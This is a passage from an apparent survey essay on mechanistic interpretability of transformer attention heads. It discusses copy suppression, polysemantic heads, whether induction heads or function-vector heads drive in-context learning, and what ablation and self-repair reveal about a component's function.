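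However, the experimenters chose where the heads attended, so the repair tested what the heads write (their OV map) and bypassed how they select tokens (their QK map). The result supports the claim that what these heads write has the same effect on names and colours, but it doesn't show that they select tokens by the same rule. In the name task the inhibition heads depend on repetition, whereas in the colour task they were made to attend to colours that had not been repeated.

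When the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, only four of the 18 components in the circuit also belong to the Colored Objects circuit. For prompts like "The capital of France is", the overlap is four of 16, and all four are mover heads. These heads attend to "France" but promote "Paris", which earlier MLP layers appear to have made available at that position, so the description "copies the token it attends to" is wrong for this task. The heads do fit the broader description "moves information that earlier layers stored at a position", but so would many other heads.

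Merullo and colleagues also compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the output for each task in larger versions of GPT-2. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the top ten heads for names in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on colours, even though they weren't in the top ten for that task. Four copied what they attended to, and one suppressed it. A head can keep its operation on a task where the model depends on it less, so a lack of overlap isn't evidence that the operation changed.

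### One head across ordinary text

Comparing a head's behaviour on two tasks leaves out everything else it does. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to describe a single head's effect on all the kinds of text that GPT-2 small was trained on. They chose L10H7, a negative name mover in the indirect-object circuit, where it seems counterproductive because it lowers the logit of the correct name.

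They argue that the head, L10H7, suppresses copying. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the indirect-object task, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and L10H7 then lowers it through the same operation, even though copying is correct in this case.

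The head's weights support this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the OV map would change the logits if the head attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. The QK map should give a high score to an earlier token that the model is currently predicting. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest-scoring match for a prediction was the predicted token itself.

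To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, they removed everything else it did. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and kept only the part of that output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For comparison, they also replaced the head's whole direct effect on the output with an average. The share explained is

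1 − D_kept / D_removed

where D_kept is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains and D_removed is the average when the whole direct effect is gone. If removing the head's effect gave a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, for example, the share would be 77%. The actual result was 76.9%.

The 76.9% figure is a share of the size of the head's effect, not the share of occasions on which the head suppresses copying. The description was most accurate where the head mattered most, explaining 88.1% of its effect in the top 1% of cases. The remainder could come from an imprecise definition of copy suppression or from a different operation that the head performs in certain contexts. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

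Copy suppression also explains a behaviour that a contextualist could have listed as a separate function of L10H7. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that do the opposite of induction heads, lowering the logit of the token that followed an earlier match. L10H7 scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 small both on this behaviour, measured on random repeated tokens, and on copy suppression in the name task. Random tokens and sentences about Mary and John have little in common except that in both cases the model predicts a token it has already seen, so one specific description covers both behaviours.

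### Later studies of reuse

Ye, Jia and Ren (*Function Induction and Task Generalization*, 2025) gave language models false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then asked for 3+3. All six models they tested could learn to answer 7. In Gemma-2 9B, they traced the extra 1 mainly to six heads that attend from the final equals sign to the answers in the examples. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts containing ordinary sums, the model went from giving the altered answer 86% of the time to always giving the ordinary one. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

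Ye and colleagues call these function-induction heads because they carry over a rule from the examples, whereas ordinary induction heads carry over a token. When the researchers inserted each head's output into prompts such as "2=2, 3=?", one head promoted the next number, another promoted all larger digits, and others suppressed the original number or the one below it. The heads add one only in combination, so attributing that function to a single head would be a fallacy of division in Fagerberg and Garson's sense.

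The same six heads contributed when the examples added two, moved the answers to multiple-choice questions along by one letter, shifted letters in a cipher, or used base-8 arithmetic. Replacing the heads' outputs substantially reduced accuracy on all four tasks, though some ability remained on the two letter tasks. For numbers, Ye and colleagues also showed that the heads' effects changed with the size and direction of the shift, which supports describing the heads as contributing the shift that the examples imply. For letters and base 8, the evidence is mainly the drop in accuracy when the heads' outputs are replaced.

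The base-8 errors also test the description. A model can turn an ordinary two-digit sum into a base-8 one by adding two to the last digit, but only when that digit is eight or more. Sometimes the first digit must change as well. In the two situations that required a correction, Gemma failed to make the full correction in at least 83% of trials. It also made unnecessary corrections in 7% of trials where the ordinary answer was already right. The unnecessary corrections could occur because heads supply a shift without the condition for using it. The missing corrections are more common and suggest that the model often fails to infer the shift at all. Ye and colleagues limit their claim to tasks whose second step is some kind of shift.

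Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found reuse of a different kind of component in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Feature directions that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition were also active in text with no explicit sum, such as journal citations. The year in a citation can be worked out by adding the volume number to a starting year, so the same operation would be useful there.

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that are reused across languages. To translate "it" into German, for example, a model may need to find the noun that "it" refers to in an earlier sentence, because the German pronoun depends on the noun's gender. Maka and colleagues forced a head to place 99% of its attention on a chosen clue and checked whether the model more often preferred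 the correct translation. They studied four models and 50 combinations of model, language pair and type of ambiguity. Because testing every head would take too long, they first used gradients to estimate which heads would help.

Maka and colleagues found at least one "general-purpose" head in each of the four models, meaning a head that improved translation across different clues, languages and types of ambiguity. They also tested EuroLLM 1.7B on the indirect-object task. Forcing one head to follow any of five different links between names strengthened the model's preference for the correct name.

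As in the experiment on colours, the researchers chose where the heads attended. A head that helps when forced to attend to the clue may not attend to it without intervention, and many heads that did attend to it gave no improvement when forced to attend more. Maka and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose head writes something that its uses have in common, but they leave the details to future work. Until someone identifies what the head writes, the result shows that it could have several uses, but not that it performs the same operation in each.

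### Components with unrelated roles

A component is polysemantic if it responds or contributes to several unrelated things. Early work on attention heads tended to give each head a single label. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), for example, described heads in translation models as attending to adjacent words, grammatically related words or rare words. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) tested each label separately on BERT, an early transformer, and found that on average 70.9% of the heads with a grammatical role also had a local one. Grammatically related words are often close together, so one attention pattern could fit both labels.

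*Successor Heads* (2023) describes a clearer case of a component that performs more than one operation. Successor heads promote the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", but one of them also completes acronyms and sometimes copies earlier tokens. After "the First Limited Corporation", it might contribute to either "Second" or "FLC". A description broad enough to cover both finding the next item in a series and putting initials together would be too vague to be useful.

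Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) adds that this polysemanticity appears to increase with model size. It also explains that ablating such a head disrupts all its functions together, so the experiment shows that the head matters but not what it does.

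Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, counted operations in a newer model, Mistral-7B, as it processed passages from four novels. He divided the attention of its 1,024 heads among twelve operations according to where the attended token was, leaving out attention to "sink" tokens, which heads attend to when they have nothing to add to the output. The median head's most common operation accounted for only 23% of its remaining attention. By this measure, 1,005 heads were diffuse and only one came close to having a single operation.

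These figures depend heavily on the categories. Attending 9 to 16 tokens back and attending 17 to 64 tokens back count as separate operations, although a head that gathers nearby text might do both. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local heads. Oskin's count also covers only where heads attend, but a head can attend to two kinds of token and do the same thing with each.

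### Several functions or the wrong part

A polysemantic component might have several functions, or it might be the wrong unit to analyze. Superposition is a well-developed version of the second explanation for neurons. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its activations and letting the directions overlap.

Two neurons are enough for an example with three features:

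A = (1, 0)

B = (−½, √3/2)

C = (−½, −√3/2)

Each pair gives the two neurons' activations when that feature alone is present. A later component can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction. If only A is present, the dot product is 1 for A and −½ for B and C, so a component that treats negative values as zero detects only A. If A and B are both present, the dot products for A and B are only ½, so the scheme works best for features that rarely occur together. The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to B and C, so the function of detecting a single feature should be assigned to a direction rather than to a neuron.

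This explanation fits the successor head less well. *Successor Heads* notes that succession and acronyms can both be relevant at the same point in a text, which is where overlapping features interfere most.

Attention heads also have more internal unity than a pair of neurons that happen to share several features. At each position, a head calculates one set of attention weights, and everything it writes there depends on them, so two roles of the same head can interfere with each other. This interference caused the error "keep … in bay" in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models. Treating the head as two parts would hide the cause of the error. Researchers could test whether a head is one part by trying to change one of its roles. If they can do so without affecting the others, the head is a group of separate parts, but if the roles constrain each other, it is one part with several functions.

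Feature dictionaries are the main tool for finding smaller parts. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a long list of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them:

z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here z combines the outputs of all the heads in a layer, each d is a feature direction, each f is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. In GPT-2 small, usually no more than about 20 features were active at a time. Because each head occupies its own section of z, the length of the matching section of d shows roughly how much of the feature that head writes. The researchers examined the ten features each head was most responsible for and estimated from these inspections that 90% of heads are polysemantic.

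The dictionaries do not settle which parts are the right ones. They contain features such as "'board' comes next by induction", which is active at the second "black" in a text where "blackboard" has already appeared. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features like this, each for a different token. A head that applied a single matching and copying operation to every token could write all of them. Proponents of the fixed-working and contextualist positions disagree about whether such a list of features amounts to many functions or to one operation with many possible contents, and the dictionaries leave that to be judged.

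The dictionaries are also incomplete. Replacing a layer's output in GPT-2 small with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved between 76% and 99% of the layer's contribution to prediction, depending on the layer. The researchers could interpret between 60% and 97% of the features in samples of 30, again depending on the layer. A feature can also be spread over several heads, so that no single head has it as its own function.

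Features are more useful for improving a description than for counting functions. Models often have several induction heads that seem redundant. Kissane and colleagues suspected from the features that some of these heads respond mainly when a long stretch of text matches and others when only a short stretch does, and further analysis confirmed the difference. The description "matches and copies" was true of all these heads but too coarse to distinguish them.

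### Fixed workings and contextualism

Copy suppression is the kind of case Bergeron and Anderson need, because the description is specific enough to be proved wrong, agrees with the head's weights, and covers most of the head's effect on ordinary text. Results from the repaired colour task also suggest that the inhibition heads and the negative mover have fixed workings, at least in what they write. But researchers chose these few heads because they were important or puzzling, so they provide little evidence about how common fixed workings are. The successor head is a counterexample to the claim that every head has one.

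Burnston recommends treating a known function as a starting hypothesis for a new task. Merullo and colleagues proceeded this way, and their hypothesis did well. A list of functions with their contexts describes the successor head more accurately than a single working does, and the same may be true of most heads if Kissane and colleagues' estimate is right. Barack's idea of stable competences fits the heads in GPT-2 XL that still copied colours when the model barely depended on them, though his view is hard to refute in a model whose weights don't change.

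Someone who believes that each component has one operation could respond to polysemantic heads by treating feature directions as the components instead. This can save the claim, but sometimes loses what made it interesting, which is that one operation serves many uses. A feature that only predicts "board" has hardly more than one use. The addition features are a better example because they perform a narrow operation that is useful in several kinds of text.

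Researchers could settle the disagreement about the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit by testing whether the heads' OV maps also pass on the attended token's position when the model is repeating text. If they do, one fuller description covers both cases. If the position signal appears only in sentences like the one about Mary and John, the contextualist is right about these heads.

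## Whether the operation of induction heads explains in-context learning

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads carry out most of the in-context learning in large transformers. Their proposal is the best-known case of giving one component both a mechanistic and a task-level description. The evidence that these heads match and copy tokens is strong. Whether this operation explains in-context learning depends on the measure used and the size of the model.

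### The case made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated random tokens. They then gave six arguments that the same heads are responsible for in-context learning in general, which they measured by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

One argument was that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. In models with more than one layer, both changes happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between early and late tokens rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early in it, on geometric average. One-layer models acquired neither the heads nor much in-context learning.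 The models' predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* also changed as one would expect if they were copying from earlier text. They got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs repeatedly, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In the altered models, each head could mix its key for position j (what it compares with the current token) with the key for the position before:

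new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. A head can then match on the previous token without help from a previous-token head, so even a one-layer model can perform induction. One-layer models modified this way did acquire in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence came from ablating the induction heads in small attention-only models, which removed almost all of the in-context learning. But Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their large models, where they relied partly on examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another head sorted phrases such as "June grape" and "blue pear" by the pattern they followed, placing about 65% of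 its attention on earlier examples of the right category. Both heads passed the test on random tokens, although the translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally.

The other two arguments were more theoretical. Copying what followed similar text is a kind of nearest-neighbour prediction, which should improve as the context supplies more examples. And since large and small models showed similar changes during training, the simplest explanation was that they used the same mechanism. Olsson and colleagues graded the combined evidence as follows:

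| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also described an alternative that their evidence couldn't exclude. The abrupt change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then form at the same time as other combinations of heads, and in a large model those other combinations might account for more of the in-context learning.

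The examples in the large model also show a gap in the argument. The test on random tokens checks whether a head copies what followed an identical token, whereas the proposal about large models requires heads to match and copy by similarity. A head might do both, as the translation head appears to, but passing the test is not evidence that it matches and copies by similarity.

### What the two measures count

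The measure based on loss is a difference between two positions:

D = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

Here L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. Because D is the difference between them, it is unaffected by anything that changes both equally. If ablating some heads raised the loss by 0.3 at both positions, D would stay the same even though the model predicted text much worse. D can also be higher in a worse model. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained a "looped" model, which runs some of its layers twice on each input. Its predictions improved more along the text than those of an ordinary model, but they remained worse even at the end.

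Few-shot accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right answer after seeing a few solved examples. It covers both extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt, such as picking the first word of a list, and abstractive tasks, where it doesn't. In an abstractive task such as completing "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a head that copied an earlier capital would promote the wrong word.

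Even on an abstractive task, copying can help if there are only a few possible answers. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a division of few-shot learning into recognising which labels are possible and learning which inputs go with which labels. A head that raises the logits of all the labels in the examples could help the model recognise the possible labels without helping it learn which inputs they go with.

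"Induction heads support in-context learning" therefore combines several claims. The claim about D follows most easily from how the heads work, because a longer text contains more earlier passages to copy from. The claim about abstractive tasks needs a further explanation of how copying leads to an answer that doesn't appear in the text.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two measures directly. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a rival explanation for in-context learning.

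A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task. To make one, researchers average the outputs of certain heads over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, then add the averages together. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) gives the example of a vector for antonyms, which can make a model produce antonyms when someone inserts it into a prompt without any examples. To find the heads that carry such vectors, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain for the correct answer y:

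score = f(y, shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced) − f(y, shuffled prompt)

where f is the model's output for y. They averaged the scores over many tasks and took the top 2% of heads as function-vector heads. They also took the top 2% by prefix matching as induction heads.

The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But in most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. This could mislead an ablation study, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second set of ablations in which they removed one kind of head but spared the top 2% of the other. They replaced the outputs of 1–20% of a model's heads with averages and tested the model on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples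 in each prompt.

Ablating induction heads without sparing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did, which agrees with earlier studies by Crosbie and Shutova and by Bansal and colleagues. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the function-vector heads, ablating induction heads had about the same effect as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

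By contrast, ablating induction heads reduced D more than ablating function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although this gap narrowed in larger models. Both sides of the earlier disagreement could therefore be right about what they had measured.

Yin and Steinhardt's comparison between induction heads and function-vector heads is somewhat uneven, because they selected induction heads by where the heads attend but function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers. It is therefore not very surprising that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, even though most of the test tasks were not used to select them. The comparison with random heads avoids this problem and is stronger evidence against the 2022 proposal.

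Because the experiment spares heads that score highly on both measures, it shows only that heads with a high induction score and a low function-vector score contribute little to few-shot accuracy in larger models. Ablating a head that performs both operations removes both, and sparing it preserves both, so neither experiment can show whether matching and copying is part of how that head contributes.

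"Function-vector head" is itself a task-level label. It identifies heads that help a model carry out a demonstrated task, but it does not specify how they produce their outputs and may cover different operations. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* divides candidate heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers" and reports that removing the two kinds had opposite effects on accuracy.

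### Later experiments on trained models

Kapl and colleagues repeated these ablations in three models of about 3 billion parameters: an ordinary transformer, the looped model and a "grown" model that began with four layers and added more by duplicating them during training. In all three, ablating function-vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads did more damage to D. When they ablated larger shares of the heads, removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends on how it was built, even among models of similar size.

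They also measured the loss at each position after ablating 9% of the heads. The increase in loss from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing along the text. In the ordinary model, though, function-vector heads remained more important even for late tokens. D captures little of their contribution because they help at early and late positions alike. So the result that favours induction heads concerns only how much prediction improves along the text.

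Induction heads are much more closely linked to in-context learning on tasks made of repeated material. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to learn synthetic token sequences from the prompt. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level after all their induction heads were ablated. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference to any of the models.

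Feucht and colleagues found that models without their token-level induction heads paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word, so the models could still convey the content through another mechanism. Removing only one head gives less consistent results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the single strongest induction head in small open models and tested how well they completed copied sequences. This hurt performance clearly more than ablating random heads did in three models, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. A high induction score therefore doesn't guarantee that a head is important even for copying, the task closest to its operation.

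### Training a model with less reason to copy

Ablating heads in a fully trained model can't show whether induction heads were needed earlier in training for other abilities to develop. Yin and Steinhardt found that in the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when the induction heads appeared and continued to rise.

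Yin and Steinhardt considered two explanations. Induction might help a head develop a more effective operation, which then replaces it. Or the head might keep induction and add other operations, which would make its attention pattern more varied and lower its induction score. They found the first explanation more plausible, partly because function-vector heads with low induction scores mattered a great deal, but neither explanation easily accounts for all the heads.

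In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether the early rise of induction is necessary. They trained a model with a billion parameters in the usual way and another, Hapax, with less reward for copying. Hapax's training ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the text. In "lamp river coin lamp river", for example, the second "river" would not count toward the loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

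The method greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for Hapax. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, scored 93.5%, so the difference wasn't due to having less training data. During training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in Hapax. Six of the ten strongest prefix-matching heads in Hapax suppressed the token an induction head would copy.

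Hapax still learned from examples. Its average accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks was 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one can appear in the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore also tested the models on prompts where it didn't, and Hapax scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The change was largest on three tasks that involved whole sentences, where the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7% and Hapax rose from 9.4% to 18.1%. Much of the ordinary model's success on those tasks had apparently come from repeating labels. Copying a wrong label could also hide what the ordinary model had learned about a task, so its lower score on prompts without the correct answer doesn't show that it had learned less than Hapax.

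By contrast, D rose suddenly in the ordinary model and got worse over training in Hapax. When Şahin and colleagues calculated D only from tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden rise disappeared and Hapax did at least as well as the ordinary model. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed seems to be mostly the result of the model learning to copy, because tokens that copying can predict are common enough in ordinary text to dominate the average.

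This is the best evidence that abstractive learning doesn't depend on the usual surge of induction heads. Hapax retained some matching and copying, however, so the result doesn't show that such learning could develop without any. In a stricter version, the program also ignored near-copies, such as the same word with and without a space before it. The resulting model scored lower than the ordinary one on the standard prompts, but when the examples excluded the answer, it did better on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, although further runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. All the models did badly on some tasks, and harder forms of in-context learning might depend on induction in ways that these tasks can't reveal.

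Hapax also developed function-vector heads that were important for abstractive tasks. If induction heads help function-vector heads develop, a model apparently needs far fewer and weaker induction heads than ordinary training produces.

### Whether the pattern or the effect comes first

If a head's attention pattern reliably indicated its contribution, the two should appear together in training. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, checked this for other kinds of head in three models with about a billion parameters or more. Xu took heads that had a recognisable pattern at the end of training and examined them at earlier stages. Xu measured the pattern by selectivity, which compares a head's attention to its usual target with its attention to random positions. A selectivity of 30 was enough to classify the head.

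To measure the heads' effect, Xu set their outputs to zero and compared how much next-token prediction worsened with how much it worsened for five random sets of the same size. "Function" here means that a group of heads matters more for prediction than random heads do, without specifying what the heads contribute.

In OLMo 1B, after 2 billion tokens of training, heads that would later attend to the first token of the text had a selectivity of only 0.6, but ablating them reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than ablating random heads. In Pythia 1B, after 1 billion tokens, previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74, but ablating them left accuracy about the same and slightly improved the loss relative to the random sets. Xu concludes that a head's attention pattern and its function differ, because a pattern that was only a less sensitive sign of the function could appear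 after the function but not before it.

The second case may have a simple explanation. Xu tested the previous-token heads at step 512, but according to Yin and Steinhardt, induction heads appear in Pythia models at around step 1,000. The traces that previous-token heads write might have had little use until later heads could match them. This wouldn't explain why the loss improved, and Xu leaves the cause open. But the case illustrates how a component can perform an operation before the rest of the network can use the result.

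The first case is harder to interpret. Heads often attend to the first token when they are adding little to the output, so this pattern poorly describes what they contribute. Their early effect may also have come from a different operation that they performed at that stage of training. Xu found a similar early effect in Pythia and in a third model, OLMoE, but each comparison used only five random sets, and setting outputs to zero can disrupt a model in unusual ways. The results show that an attention pattern isn't sufficient evidence of an effect, but because neither case involved induction heads, they don't establish which of the two arises first for induction.

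Şahin and colleagues found that even prefix matching can begin without training to copy. They took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is still very low, but some of the heads that responded most were among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training. Random starting weights can evidently give a head a slight tendency towards prefix matching before training.

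### From an operation to a task-level function

Verifying a component's operation most directly supports a description of its role in a task when the operation is almost the whole task. For example, a head that finds the token that should come next in a repeated sequence and raises its logit helps the model repeat the sequence, unless other components cancel or duplicate its work. Researchers then need only check that the model depends on the head, as they did for induction heads as a group with the ablations on synthetic sequences.

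To show that induction heads contribute to a broader ability, researchers must first specify the task in a way that doesn't already favour the heads' known operation. D mixes text that a model can copy with text that it can't, so there could be a large effect on D without any effect on abstractive learning. Researchers must then show that removing induction heads impairs the task more than removing comparable heads does. Even this would support only the task-level description, because the heads could support in-context learning by an operation other than the one researchers had verified. In the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, for example, induction heads help by passing on a position, which the usual account of copying leaves out.

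Showing that a head supports the task *by* copying requires results that copying in particular would predict. Ablating the head should raise the loss where the text repeats itself, lower it where repetition misleads the model, as at the first "Mrs Potter", and make little direct difference where there is nothing to copy. If ablation also reduced accuracy on prompts whose answers couldn't be copied, copying alone would not explain the head's role. Researchers would have to look for a second operation, or for later components that turn the copied material into an answer.

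By these standards, matching and copying explains most in-context learning in small attention-only models and a substantial part of the improvement along a text in larger ones. It also explains some few-shot successes, especially where the examples contain the answer. For abstractive tasks in models with more than a billion parameters, the evidence now favours function-vector heads, and literal copying appears to contribute little. Induction heads may still contribute to these tasks by matching similar ideas, but that proposal needs its own test, because the random-token test can't distinguish a head that generalises from one that only repeats. Researchers know that function-vector heads help with these tasks but haven't yet established how they do so.

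## What removing a component shows about its function

The argument that function-vector heads, rather than induction heads, are responsible for few-shot learning rests mainly on ablations. An ablation shows that a behaviour depends on a component, but not what the component does. A lamp goes out if its bulb is removed or its cable is cut, although the bulb and the cable do different things. Later components can also compensate for the ablated one, which makes the size of the drop in performance hard to interpret.

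### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish the total effect of an ablation from its direct effect. If y is the logit of some token, then

total effect = y(component removed) − y(intact)

direct effect = y(component removed, all others held at their intact values) − y(intact)

The total effect of removing a component includes the resulting changes in later components, while the direct effect is measured with those components held fixed. A component that works through others, such as a previous-token head, can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect.

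Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit. When researchers remove the head, later components restore 1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The direct effect of the removal is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.6. The difference of 1.4 is the amount of self-repair, or compensation by the rest of the model.

Whether the head's real contribution to the task is 2.0 or 0.6 depends on how the 1.4 arises. A later component might be a backup, which adds nothing while the head is working and 1.4 when the head is removed. Or it might be an eraser, which subtracts 1.4 in response to the head's output and nothing when that output is gone. The table gives the total amount that the head and the later component add to the logit.

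| | Later component is a backup | Later component is an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Head removed | 1.4 | 0 |
| Later component removed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

Removing the head lowers the answer's logit by 0.6 in either case. If the later component is a backup, the head supplies the full 2.0 in the intact model, and the ablation greatly understates its contribution. If the later component is an eraser, the head adds only 0.6 to the logit after erasure, so 2.0 describes what the head writes but overstates its effect on the task. Researchers can tell the cases apart by removing the later component alone, which changes nothing if it is a backup and raises the logit by 1.4 if it is an eraser.

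### Self-repair in language models

McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced a layer's output with its outputs on other prompts and measured the logit of the token the intact model favoured. They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, since removing a layer might also disrupt later ones. For most prompts and layers, the total effects were smaller.

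They found both kinds of compensation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to raise the favoured token's logit more than before. Late MLP layers, which usually lower that logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit of compensation to direct effect explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less. The name "Hydra effect", which suggests new heads taking over from old ones, describes that layer poorly.

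Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using general text instead of factual prompts. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss, but the amount varied widely from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted better without it. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

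One cause they identified doesn't require any other component to change its output. Before a transformer calculates logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, and no other component responds, then

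change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

For example, if a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. More than half of the head's contribution therefore seems to have been restored. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they treat the figure as rough. They attribute another part to small sets of neurons that erase a head's output when the head is present and stop when it is removed. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

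Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired. If so, ablation may measure the importance of induction heads more accurately than that of the name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

### Whether backups switch on

The name movers have eight known backups in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers and measured the difference between the model's logits for "Mary" and "John". The difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups was making up for part of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects,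 as expected of parts that can replace each other.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers measure each component only in the intact model. They therefore compare the effect of ablating each candidate before and after removing the main heads. This comparison ranks a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. It works only if the right heads are removed first, since removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups.

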